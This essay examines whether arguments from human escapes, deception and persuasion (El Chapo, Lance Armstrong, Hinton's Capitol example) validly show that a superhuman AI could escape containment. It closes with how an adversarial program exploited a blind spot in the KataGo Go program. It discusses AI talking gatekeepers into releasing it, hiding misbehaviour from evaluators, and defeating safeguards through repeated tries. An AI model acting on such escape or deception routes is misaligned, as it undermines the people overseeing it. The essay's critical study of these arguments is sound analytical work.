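# When a-fortiori arguments about superhuman AI are valid and when they mislead

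## Which arguments run from human adversaries to superhuman AI?

Many arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) start from people. One is that because drug lords have run their cartels from prison cells, a machine cleverer than any drug lord could surely get its way from inside a computer. This is an a-fortiori argument, in which what holds in one case is taken to hold necessarily in a second case further along the same scale. The drug lord is the source case, which we already know about, and the AI is the target case, which the argument draws a conclusion about. The scale is the property that ranks the two, here something like cunning.

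People reason this way every day, and they are usually right to. Some of these inferences run from greater to lesser. For example, a door high enough for someone two metres tall is high enough for a child. Others run from lesser to greater. If the police fine drivers who go 10 kilometres an hour over the limit, they will also fine a driver who goes 20 over.

From one agent's success at a task, we can infer that a more able agent would succeed, and from its failure, that a less able one would fail. If a ten-year-old can pick a lock, so can a locksmith, and if the locksmith can't, neither can the ten-year-old. Most a-fortiori arguments about AI are inferences from success. They start with a human adversary, meaning a person who sets out to defeat a safeguard such as a wall, a rule or a lie detector, who has succeeded. They conclude that a superhuman AI, one that does better than the best humans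 at the task in question, would succeed too. The familiar complaint that we cannot even stop humans from defeating a safeguard is the same argument from the defender's side.

### The arguments as people make them

The prison version comes from Said (2023), in *The El Chapo model of AI containment*. The mob boss Lucky Luciano controlled New York Harbor from a cell, and Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán kept leading the Sinaloa Cartel through surrogates while bribing "nearly everyone" in his Mexican prison. Said calls Guzmán "a mere mortal" and asks why anyone should run a powerful AI under weaker security than the Colorado supermax that holds him now. The AI is supposed to be both more capable than Guzmán and less tightly confined. Guzmán could speak to only a few outsiders, whereas anyone on the internet can start a conversation with a chatbot. Said concludes only that El Chapo is an "existence proof"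 that a confined agent can do damage through other people, while professing not to know how likely the AI version is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they think a sufficiently smart AI "likely could" manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. They give a human example in a footnote, where Yudkowsky played the AI in a private chat and talked a human gatekeeper into letting it out. They say readers often mistake this for their main argument, which needs no comparison with human manipulators and is that any channel that lets a confined AI do something useful also lets it do something harmful.

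The best-known example about persuasion comes from Geoffrey Hinton. In May 2023, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he told a conference that "if you can manipulate people, you can invade a building in Washington" without going there. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he named Donald Trump as the case he had in mind, saying Trump had managed to invade the Capitol "without ever going there just by talking to people". He argued that an AI much more intelligent than us could likewise "persuade us to do all sorts of things", and that it would talk to whoever was in charge of its off switch.

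*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument from Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte, and summarizes it as "if he could do it so can an ASI!" (artificial superintelligence). The AI would pick one or more human proxies and help them take over a country. The author uses the dictators to show that at least one route to power exists, but doesn't expect an AI to take it, because it would probably have faster ones.

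Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes, names two problems after examples of human deception. The first takes its name from the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times in a row while officials caught many of his rivals doping. More than five years passed after his last win before an investigation concluded that he had doped too. Developers whose AI stops misbehaving in tests are in much the same position as cycling's drug testers, because training may have made the AI either honest or better at hiding its misbehavior. The second problem takes its name from King Lear, whose daughters flattered him while he was deciding their fate and showed their contempt once they held power.

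Strictly, the Armstrong comparison is between equals, because Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine AI systems about as capable as people. Later in the same post, he turns to AI far beyond human ability. He warns that methods that worked on human-like systems may stop working, and compares the task to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials.

In computer security, the argument starts from the long record of successful break-ins. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI companies train their models on internet-connected machines even though "humanity has a terrible track record of cybersecurity". They cite the compromise of American telecommunications networks as a recent example. They imply, but don't state, that if human hackers get through such defences, a better hacker will too.

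The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares how hard the defender's job is, with little reference to the adversary's skill. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024, he said that the victim of an ordinary hack gets a new password and a new credit card and moves on. Controlling a superintelligence, he argued, would mean writing "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs" and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. One might infer that people who cannot write secure software in many attempts will not do so in one.

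The arguments about alignment are the most sweeping. An AI is aligned when its goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Another LessWrong post, *The idea of an “aligned superintelligence” seems misguided*, asks whether "maybe we could first try to align a politician?" It answers "Nope", and gives the same answer for a foreign state. On this view, states behave well towards each other only where both gain from it or one has the upper hand.

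*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) takes its source case from theology. It says God "faced a similar Control Problem with people", and that the human version may be harder because the problem could turn out to be how to control God. The comparison is odd because God is far superior to the people he designed, while human designers would be inferior to a superhuman AI. The reasoning seems to be that if a superior designer failed to control its creation, an inferior one is very unlikely to succeed.

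Some writers start from present-day AI instead of people. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* reports Yampolskiy's finding that we cannot understand how AI works now or predict what it will do. According to the article, that failure with systems well short of superintelligence "nixes any hope" of controlling smarter ones. Said's argument from El Chapo has the same form but concludes only that something is possible, whereas this one concludes that control is impossible.

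Sceptics also reverse the argument, inferring from what the best humans have failed to do that AI will fail too. The popular source is Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, which gives examples of brilliant people who cannot get their way even with a pet. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes and rejects a more political version, which holds that dictators needed luck and the right historical moment. People sometimes find themselves with enormous power, the argument goes, but nobody can steer towards it reliably, so perhaps nothing can. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans years in advance, and that "the smarter you are the less 'luck' is needed".

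The reversed argument infers from a locksmith's failure that someone better than the locksmith would also fail. The everyday pattern doesn't support that inference, so the argument needs another premise. It may be that extra ability doesn't help with the task, or that the AI ranks lower than the humans on another property, such as money, allies or having a body.

### How far above us is the AI supposed to be?

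These arguments use several terms for the AI they are about, and the terms imply different levels of ability. "Superhuman" is the weakest and has to be tied to a task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman at chess but may be unable to do anything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves the stronger term, "superintelligence", for an intellect that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique that quotes this definition, calls it "provocative but fuzzy" and prefers to discuss the risks one narrow task at a time, because performance on a narrow task is easier to specify.

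Other definitions differ mainly in whom the AI has to beat. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human-level cognition". A 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers requires much more: a superintelligence has to outperform "large human-expert collectives on virtually all tasks". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarises the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 462*. Under this definition, an AI would have to beat a large organisation of cryptographers, not just the best one alive, and do the same in nearly every other field. In this report, superintelligence means AI that does far better than the best humans, or groups of them, at virtually every cognitive task.

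No such system exists as of late 2026, but AI is already superhuman at some single tasks, such as persuasion by text. Clark reports a study by researchers from Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and the UK AI Security Institute, with four experiments covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems changed people's views on British policy questions more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked their issues, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. The AI also beat professional fundraisers at raising real money for Save the Children. Its edge over the best-coached debaters vanished when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and human-length messages, so "superhuman" here seems to mean mostly that the AI can give a person more information in the same time. Another example comes from AI research, where the start-up Recursive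 built a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. The system has set records for training small language models and for speeding up the code that runs on AI chips.

### Why the form persuades

Most of the examples above don't depend on any fact about how AI works, though the Scientific American piece is an exception because it starts from how little we understand today's systems. Hinton knows as much about the inside of a neural network as almost anyone, yet when he explained his pessimism in May 2023, he appealed to a ranking by intelligence. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that he knew of no case where something less intelligent controls something more intelligent. He also asked his listeners to imagine something as far above us as we are above a frog, a comparison that doesn't depend on how computers work. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability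 of AI* (2020) likewise gathers arguments and evidence "from multiple domains" to show that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled", though nobody had yet built that kind of machine.

A-fortiori arguments are attractive in this field because the machine they concern does not exist yet. In the One Decision interview, Hinton said of future AI that "nobody even knows how to think about" it, and a little later he used the Capitol example with no sign of doubt. The two remarks are more compatible than they may seem, because someone who cannot predict what a system will want, or how it will be built, can still say that it will be smarter than a person, since that is part of the description. In the standard case for AI risk, as Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the earlier steps concern how AI gets its goals and why it might resist correction, but the last step rests on superiority alone. A superintelligence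 would be so far ahead in planning, speed, memory and persuasion that regaining control of it would be "virtually impossible". This step does not require specifying which of our countermeasures it would defeat, or how.

The human cases also help because most readers can follow a story about a bribed prison guard or a cyclist who doped, while few can judge a claim about what training does to a neural network. Said openly recommends El Chapo as "an effective way of convincing people" that an AI could do harm from inside a computer.

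Said also uses the story to shift the burden of proof. After comparing the Mexican prison with the looser controls on AI, Said asks critics for reasons to be confident that weaker security will be enough, and is less interested in reasons why it *might* be enough. A reader who accepts those terms has to explain why the smarter prisoner wouldn't escape, knowing only that it is smarter. Sceptics can shift the burden in the same way. They can point to all the brilliant people who never came close to ruling a country, and leave the other side to explain what a machine would do differently. This argument doesn't require a theory of neural networks either.

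## Which premises does such an argument need?

Judges frequently argue a fortiori, often in a single sentence. In *Arguing a fortiori*, the legal philosopher Duarte d'Almeida (2017) works out the premises such an argument leaves unstated. His main example is a remark about a friend: "He does not touch cider; he will certainly refuse whisky."

On its own, the remark about cider proves nothing about whisky, because a person can refuse one and drink the other. The speaker must have some reason for the refusal in mind, and the natural guess is that cider is too alcoholic for the friend. With that guess filled in, the argument runs:

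1. There is a level of alcohol, T, such that the friend refuses any drink with that much alcohol or more.
2. Cider has at least T.
3. Whisky has more alcohol than cider.
4. So whisky has at least T (from 2 and 3).
5. So the friend will refuse whisky (from 1 and 4).

Alcohol content is the scale, cider is the source case and whisky is the target case. T is the threshold, the point on the scale where the outcome changes, here from accepting a drink to refusing it. Once the first three lines are accepted, the rest is hard to dispute, because if cider is over the threshold, anything stronger is too.

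The speaker's words about cider are not on the list. Lines 1 and 2 imply that the friend refuses cider, so the speaker has offered one conclusion in support of another and left out every premise that connects them. Duarte d'Almeida thinks this is typical. It gives a-fortiori arguments much of their rhetorical force and makes them hard to assess.

The speaker doesn't need any figures either. You can know that the friend draws a line somewhere, that cider is over it and that whisky is stronger than cider, without knowing how strong whisky is or exactly where the line is. Duarte d'Almeida thinks the main point of arguing this way is to get round that kind of ignorance. This makes the argument well suited to AI, because nobody can say how good a future machine will be at escaping from confinement, or how good it would have to be to succeed.

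Now suppose the friend refuses cider because he can't stand apples. What the speaker said is still true, since the friend doesn't touch cider and whisky is stronger. But the argument fails because of the friend's reason for refusing cider, which the speaker never mentioned. His refusal no longer shows that cider exceeds his limit on alcohol, and he may have no such limit. He may happily drink whisky, which contains no apples, or he may refuse it for some other reason, but his refusal of cider isn't evidence either way.

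Duarte d'Almeida took the example from the legal scholar David Daube but left out that Daube's friend was a teetotaller. If we know that, we can conclude that he will refuse whisky without mentioning cider. Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument about boxing an AI, that any useful channel is also a dangerous one, resembles Daube's version. If that argument is right, its conclusion follows without the story of the human gatekeeper, just as Daube's follows without the cider.

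The direction of the comparison also matters. If cider is too strong for the friend, a weaker drink such as beer may or may not be. If he drinks cider, we still can't tell whether he would drink whisky, which is stronger. The sceptics' reversed argument has this second form. Martinjak and Pruś (2025), in *A Refined Concept of A Fortiori Arguments for Argumentation Theory*, examined sixteen variants of the a-fortiori argument and found that only eight are valid.

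### Do true premises guarantee the conclusion?

An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion cannot be false while all its premises are true. Duarte d'Almeida holds that every argument of the cider-and-whisky form is valid once its premises are written out. Even Sion (2018) "largely" agrees on this point in *Exposing Fake Logic*, a self-published and very hostile critique of Duarte d'Almeida's paper. Fabião (2023), in *On A Fortiori Arguments*, holds instead that these arguments are only "quasi-logical" and that their conclusions may be false even if we grant the premises.

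Fabião's example is a ruling of the Portuguese Constitutional Court. Portuguese law forbids a citizen to endorse two rival candidacies for the same municipal body, but no rule covered someone who had formally endorsed one candidacy while standing for office in another. The court held that if the law forbids the double endorsement, a fortiori it forbids this too. Fabião reconstructs the reasoning by ranking acts on a scale of how badly they undermine a person's commitment to a political programme. On this scale, endorsing two candidacies is bad enough to be forbidden, and endorsing one while standing for another is worse.

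He finds this plausible but gives two reasons for not treating it as proof. First, nobody can establish that the law is really about commitment to a programme, since the legislators may have had several purposes or left them unstated. Second, a parliament can enact what it likes, so it may at any time permit an act that ranks above the supposed threshold.

Both of these are doubts about the premises. If parliament permits an act above the line, the premise that the law forbids everything above the line is false. To show that the form is invalid, Fabião would need to describe a case in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and he has not done so. His own reconstruction makes that even harder, because it adds a premise, the "hereditary proposition", that what holds of the source passes to the target.

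The two men seem to disagree mostly about what belongs to the argument. For Duarte d'Almeida, the argument is the complete list of premises, spoken and unspoken, and the logician asks only what would follow if they were all true. Fabião also counts the step by which a court arrives at those premises, including its guess about the purpose of the law, and reasoning that contains a guess can't guarantee a true result. Moreso (2025), in *A fortiori arguments*, takes a position that leaves room for both. The argument as lawyers usually present it is not valid, but it becomes valid when they make its presupposed premises explicit. (He adds that some legal comparisons don't use a scale at all. Those about AI nearly always do, since they turn on one party being cleverer or more skilled than another.)

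Line 1 may have exceptions. Suppose the friend's son makes wine and badly wants his father's opinion of a new bottle. The friend may drink it even though it is over his line, so the premise is not strictly true. Duarte d'Almeida qualifies the premise so that the friend refuses any drink over the line if "there are no defeating considerations". The form stays valid, but someone now has to check that there are none. Martinjak and Pruś prefer to treat the whole argument as plausible and open to defeat. They quote a remark that a weaker man with special training may lift more weight than a stronger one, and that audiences still accept the general rule.

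The choice between these views makes very little difference to arguments about AI. The El Chapo argument doesn't fail merely because it is a fortiori, and putting it into valid form doesn't prove that an AI would escape. On either view, someone has to find and test the missing premises, and Fabião's advice against treating such arguments as "argumentation stoppers" is sound.

### "We cannot even confine humans"

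People who say that we cannot even confine humans, so surely not a superhuman AI, are leaving out as much as the speaker who mentioned the cider. Written out in the same form, their argument is:

1. There is a level of skill at escaping such that any adversary with that much skill or more gets out of the confinement we build.
2. Some human prisoners have that much skill.
3. A superhuman AI has more skill at escaping than those prisoners.
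4. So the AI has at least that much skill.
5. So the AI gets out.

Each premise can go wrong in its own way, and so can the step from "some prisoners got out" to whatever the speaker finally concludes about AI. That gives five checks, which apply equally to arguments about lies, hacking or persuasion:

1. Source claim: do we really fail against humans, and how often?
2. Cause: do we fail because of the adversary's ability, or because of neglect, cost, law or sheer numbers?
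3. Ranking: does the AI have more of that ability?
4. Fixed threshold: does the threshold stay put, with the same safeguards and the same starting position?
5. Strength of conclusion: does the conclusion claim more than the premises give?

Martinjak and Pruś propose four questions for a-fortiori arguments in general, which overlap with the list. They ask whether the ranking is right, whether the source has the property in question *because of* its place on the scale, whether the source and target differ in some other way that matters, and whether the scale has an upper or lower limit. They don't ask whether the conclusion is too strong, though that is perhaps the most common fault in arguments about AI.

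The source claim "We cannot confine humans" is false if it means that prisoners always escape and true if it means that some have, but the second reading supports much less. One escape shows that someone with that prisoner's skill could get out of that prison as it was that day, not that the same person would get out of another prison or escape again. A stronger claim requires knowing how many prisoners tried to escape and how many succeeded. The stories people remember are a poor guide to this because the news covers escapes but not sentences served without incident.

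**Cause.** The weaker agent must have succeeded because of the ability that the AI has more of. Suppose a guard forgets to lock a gate and a prisoner walks out. The prisoner's skill had nothing to do with the escape. A pessimist about AI may still conclude that an AI will get out if the people who run it are as careless as that guard. But it would also get out if it were no cleverer than the prisoner, so the argument doesn't depend on its superhuman ability. The practical lesson is different too, since the remedy for an unlocked gate is to lock it, however clever the prisoner.

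Other causes of escape raise other questions about AI. A prison may have a weak wall because a better one costs too much, and then we should ask what an AI company would be willing to pay for security. The law may require a prison to admit lawyers and visitors, who can carry messages out, and it isn't obvious that an AI would have a right to such visits. When thousands of people try to escape, a few will succeed even if each has poor odds. Guzmán's case involved a great deal of money, and an AI might have a lot or none.

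Real escapes usually have several causes. For example, a clever prisoner may notice that a particular guard is careless. To separate the effect of the prisoner's ability from that of the guard's carelessness, we can ask whether a prisoner of ordinary ability would have escaped from the same place at the same time. If so, ability did not make the difference. An escape that only an exceptional prisoner could have managed is much better evidence about an exceptional AI.

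Duarte d'Almeida retells an old rabbinic joke that deliberately uses the same mistake about causes. Rabbi Jose ben Taddai of Tiberias, who was excommunicated for the joke, argued that the law let him marry his wife but not her daughter, so it must all the more forbid him to marry the daughter of his neighbour's wife, since it forbade him even the mother. By this reasoning, nobody could marry a woman whose mother was married. But he couldn't marry his wife's daughter because she was his own daughter too, not because of her mother's status.

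An a-fortiori argument from a human prisoner to a superhuman AI needs a premise that ranks the AI above the prisoner, and whether that premise is true depends on the scale. Duarte d'Almeida points out that for any two things, each outranks the other on some property. He gives the example of a 1919 insurance case about a wooden ship that carried drums of petrol. Witnesses had suggested that everything one could say against petrol on a steel ship applied a fortiori to a wooden one. The Court of Appeal rejected this, because what mattered to the insurer was how much risk the petrol *added*. A steel ship might survive a fire if it had no petrol on board. The wooden ship carried its own fuel oil and 600 tons of barrel staves, and would probably be lost before the flames reached the drums. So a wooden ship ranks above a steel one for danger in a fire, but below it for the extra danger that petrol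 brings.

An argument about AI can go wrong in the same way. If a prisoner escaped through family connections and bribes, an AI doesn't rank above the prisoner on the scale that mattered just because it writes better code than any human. Whether AI abilities rise together closely enough to treat them as one scale is a question of evidence. Defining the AI as superhuman at escaping makes the third premise, that the AI ranks above the prisoner, true automatically, but the speaker must then give a reason to expect that such an AI will exist.

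**Fixed threshold.** The same threshold has to apply to the prisoner and the AI. In ordinary life, thresholds change. A friend who refuses cider at lunch because he is driving home may accept whisky in the evening, although whisky is stronger. Safeguards are most likely to shift because defenders respond to the adversary they expect. Guzmán is now in a supermax prison because the authorities know what he can do. The shift can also favour the adversary, for example if developers give an AI an internet connection that no prison would give a cartel boss. How much a worse starting position offsets greater ability is again an empirical question.

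An English case from 1900 shows how an a-fortiori argument can work even when the threshold differs between the things compared. The judge had to decide whether "2 horses, 4 cows" was a specific enough description of livestock in a legal document. An earlier ruling had found "21 milch cows" too vague, and horses require more detail than cows, so no single amount of detail could serve as the threshold for both. Duarte d'Almeida reconstructs the judge's argument on a different scale, the amount of information given *relative to* the amount required. On that scale, a bare count of horses falls even further short than a bare count of cows, so the argument holds.

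One can repair the prison argument in the same way, by ranking adversaries on their skill relative to the safeguards they face. This keeps the threshold fixed but makes the third premise much harder to establish. The AI must now have a bigger lead over its safeguards than the prisoner has over the prison, rather than just more skill than the prisoner.

More ability may even hurt beyond some point. Sion notes that one scale can have several thresholds, and Martinjak and Pruś give the example of medium height, which a person can miss by being too short or too tall. Something similar could happen in a prison. If guards watch skilled inmates more closely, the chance of escape may rise with skill up to some point and then fall. An unremarkable inmate with some talent for picking locks might then do better than a famous escapologist whom the guards never leave alone.

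### It is enough for the conclusion to be like its source

The remaining check, on the strength of the conclusion, has a long history in Jewish law. The rabbis of the Talmud constantly used a-fortiori reasoning and limited it with a rule called *dayo*, meaning "it is sufficient". Hadran's *Bava Kamma 25* translates the rule as saying that it is sufficient for the conclusion "to be like its source".

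The dispute concerns an ox that gores. If it gores in a public place, its owner pays half the damage. As Steinsaltz's *Bava Kamma 25a-b* (2016) explains, the Torah does not cover goring on the injured party's own property, so the rabbis had to infer the answer. Rabbi Tarfon started from damage by eating or trampling, for which the owner pays nothing in a public place but pays in full on the injured party's property. Because the owner pays more for goring than for trampling in public, Rabbi Tarfon argued that he should pay at least as much for goring on the injured party's property, and so pay in full. The other rabbis agreed that the owner must pay, but only half. They said the inference depended on the half payment for goring in public, so it could not yield more than half.

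They found the rule in the Bible. When God punishes Miriam for speaking against her brother Moses, he says that she would have hidden in shame for seven days if her father had spat in her face. Her punishment also lasts seven days, although one might reason that she deserved fourteen because an offence against God is graver than one against a father.

Rabbi Tarfon accepted the rule in general but refused to apply it to the ox. According to Hadran's text, he reasoned that the Torah already mentions half damages for goring, so an inference that gave only half damages would have taught nothing new. That may be a fair principle for reading scripture, where readers assume that every inference is meant to teach something. It has no force elsewhere, because the fact that an argument proves less than we hoped is no evidence for a stronger conclusion.

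The English Court of Appeal reached the same result as the Talmud, without relying on it, in *Re Besterman* (1983). A widow's lawyer said that £350,000 would have been a proper award if the marriage had ended in divorce. Since the marriage had been happy until the husband died, the lawyer asked for £450,000 "by a fortiori reasoning". The court did not accept that she must be entitled to more merely because there had been no divorce. Duarte d'Almeida agrees with the court. The widow may have had a good a-fortiori argument for the *same* sum as a divorced wife, but she needed a separate argument for the extra £100,000.

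Arguments about AI often go beyond the limit set by *dayo*, that the conclusion may claim no more for the stronger case than the premise does for the weaker one. The fact that some prisoners have escaped from some prisons supports the conclusion that an AI with more of the same skill could escape from those prisons, but not that no prison could hold it or that it would do more harm once outside. Said's "existence proof" stays within the limit, but Yampolskiy's argument, as reported in Scientific American, does not. If we cannot understand or predict today's AI, the most we may infer is that we will not understand or predict a smarter one. Concluding that we will have no hope of controlling it takes a further step, because people control many things they do not fully understand and fail to control some that they do.

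The larger conclusions may still be true, but they need a premise about how the chance of escape, or the resulting harm, grows with ability. The human cases alone can't establish that premise, because nobody in them was superhuman.

### An invented example with numbers

The premises so far have treated the threshold as a sharp line, with certain success on one side and certain failure on the other. Real adversaries have better or worse chances. The following formula is invented, and so are all the figures that go into it, but it makes it easier to see how the checks interact:

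chance of a breach = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − strength))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and "ability" and "strength" are the adversary's skill and the safeguard's strength, measured on the same arbitrary scale. Only the difference between them matters. When they are equal, the adversary has a 50% chance of success. That chance approaches 100% as the adversary gets further ahead and zero as it falls further behind.

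| Adversary | Ability | Strength of safeguard | Chance in one try | Chance of at least one breach in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 2 | 12% | 92% |
| AI | 3 | 2 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Human | 0 | 6 | 0.2% | 5% |
| AI | 3 | 6 | 5% | 62% |
| AI | 3 | 8 | 0.7% | 13% |

Under the formula, a human of ability 0 has a 12% chance of breaching a safeguard of strength 2, and an AI of ability 3 has a 73% chance. The a-fortiori argument works here because the safeguard is the same and the AI has more of the ability that counts. But if we knew only that the human succeeds 12% of the time and that the AI is better, we could conclude only that the AI succeeds *at least* 12% of the time, which is *dayo* expressed in numbers. To reach 73%, we also had to know the AI's exact ability and how the chance of a breach rises with ability, and in real life we know neither.

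If the defenders raise the strength of the safeguard to 6, the AI's chance of getting out drops to 5%, which is lower than the human's chance against the old safeguard. The AI is as able as before and still far better than the human, who would have a chance of only 0.2% against the new safeguard. So the source claim and the ranking are both true, and ability decides the outcome, but the conclusion that the AI is more likely to get out than the human was is false, solely because the threshold rose.

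In this example the defenders break even at a strength of 5, because an AI that is three units better needs a safeguard that is three units stronger. The formula assumes that this extra strength is freely available. Whether real defenders can add it, and what that would require, depends on the safeguard.

Repeated tries also raise the chance of success, even when ability stays the same. If each try has a chance p of succeeding and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over 20 tries, the human's 12% becomes 92%, and the AI's 5% (4.7% before rounding) against the stronger safeguard becomes about 62%.

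The human with 20 tries at the first safeguard is more likely to succeed at least once than the much abler AI with one try, at 92% against 73%, even though each human attempt fails 88% of the time. Someone who checked only whether that safeguard had ever fallen would almost certainly find that it had, and might well conclude that we cannot even stop humans. That would be true in a sense, but the cause is the number of attempts. A person who missed this would attribute the success to human cunning and then scale that cunning up to predict what the AI would do.

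The same arithmetic can support the pessimist's case. An AI that can try repeatedly, or run as many copies at once, is much more likely to succeed at least once, even if it is no better than a person at each attempt. A safeguard of strength 5 is enough to hold an AI of ability 3 to roughly the original 12% chance of success on a single try, but holding it to that chance over 20 tries requires a strength of 8.

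All of this assumes that the tries are independent, and often they aren't. If guards catch the prisoner at the first failed attempt and move him to a cell with no window, there may be no second attempt, and the chance stays at 12%. It also stays at 12% if the only uncertainty is whether the wall has a hidden flaw that any attempt would find, because then all 20 tries succeed or fail together. However, an adversary who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. Learning from failure is an ability, so the AI's superiority would matter to the argument again, but only if the defenders allow enough failures to learn from.

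## Is a superhuman AI better at everything the argument is about?

The argument requires the AI to have more of whatever got the prisoner out. This ranking looks like the easiest of the five checks to pass, because the AI is superhuman and the prisoner is human. But Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the comparison. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his site The Technium, he argues that intelligence "is not a single dimension", and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept.

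Kelly points out that nobody has a measurement that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in most other ways. Kelly expects AI to be similarly uneven, because designers always have to trade one ability against another. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He predicts that with AI, too, "no one entity will do all we do better".

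If he is right, someone who says only that an AI would be "smarter" than El Chapo hasn't ranked the two at all.

In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blogger replies with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is better than the blogger at each of them, and so is the better centre fielder however we weight the skills. Abilities with several dimensions can therefore still be ranked when one side is ahead on all of them. But the blogger accepts that for a long time machines may be better than us at some things and worse at others.

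*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, another reply to Kelly, argues that to be dangerous, an AI only has to beat us at the skills that help it predict and influence the world, which don't include remembering acorns. An a-fortiori argument requires even less, since it concerns only the abilities needed for one task. But the same reply concedes that we don't know very well which skills matter. For example, the advantage in persuasion that Clark reports came mostly from speed, which may not help much in bribing a guard.

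When an AI is ahead on some of the necessary abilities and behind on others, whether it does the task better than a person depends on how the task combines those abilities. A hypothetical job has four steps, each requiring a different ability, and it fails if any step fails. A person who gets each step right 70% of the time will finish the job 24% of the time. An AI that gets three of the steps right 99% of the time, but the fourth only 20% of the time, will finish it 19% of the time. If any one step were enough and each could choose their best, the AI would succeed 99% of the time and the person 70%.

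A single weakness may save us from an AI whose plan needs many different skills, but not from an AI that can choose among several plans. People who argue from El Chapo seldom say which case they mean.

### Better by definition

Kelly's objection has much less force against an AI that is ahead of us by definition. In arguments about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, the AI's higher ranking follows almost entirely from the definition.

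*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a standard for superintelligence that favors the argument even more. A superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, since otherwise they could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. If planning an escape is a cognitive task like any other, a system that meets this standard will be better at it than any cartel boss.

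Even this definition covers only "virtually all" tasks, which leaves a small gap. Genewein and colleagues base their notion of intelligence on a theoretical score that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could pose, and an agent with a high average can still score low on one of them. They accept that the abilities of real systems may be "jagged", meaning well above human level in some areas and below it in others. A superintelligence would probably be ahead on most tasks, but an adversary would look for the exceptions, if there are any.

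A bigger problem is that the definition doesn't show whether any particular system meets it. "A superintelligence would out-talk any prison guard" may be true by definition, just as "a champion would win the race" is, but that doesn't show which runner is the champion. In conversation, it is easy to slip from agreeing on this claim about superintelligence to applying it to the model that an AI company plans to release next year. The claim that this model would out-talk any guard is factual and needs evidence.

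Sceptics make the same mistake in reverse when they point to something today's AI does badly and conclude that a superintelligence would do it badly too. A system with that weakness might not be a superintelligence yet.

Evidence that a system qualifies would be hard to get. Nobody is going to hire tens of thousands of experts for ten years for comparison, so evaluators will have to extrapolate from much smaller tests. The evaluation group METR already reports in the title of its latest results (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

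### A superhuman Go program that loses to a bad player

Go is an unusually clean test of the ranking premise because some Go programs are indisputably superhuman. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo had learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics chip, and one might expect that much practice to expose any simple way to beat it.

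Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, starting from random play. In ordinary self-play, a program looks ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The adversary instead used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but couldn't inspect its internals. KataGo stayed frozen, so it didn't learn from its defeats. Because a beginner would never beat the full program, the researchers first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

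The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers closed this loophole by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result.

They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found something more serious. It let KataGo build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, surrounded the group, and captured it before KataGo reacted to the danger. The more positions KataGo examines before each move, the better it plays, but it never examined enough to be safe:

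| Positions KataGo examines per move | KataGo's strength | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | About a top-100 European player | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Much stronger than the best humans | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 10 million | Far beyond the best humans | 72% |

(KataGo had the ban on early passing in the first two rows but not in the third, though this adversary didn't use the passing trick anyway.)

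The adversary is a bad Go player that even amateurs can beat. Its training went entirely into exploiting a blind spot in KataGo, and took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Other superhuman programs share the blind spot. The same strategy worked on them without further training, and human experts learned to use it themselves.

The following a-fortiori argument about these games has true premises but a false conclusion. Amateurs can beat the adversary, and KataGo is vastly better at Go than any amateur, so KataGo can beat the adversary. This is an inference from success, the kind that works for locksmiths. It fails here because beating this adversary depends on noticing that a ring of stones is in trouble, which amateurs do better than KataGo despite being weaker at Go overall.

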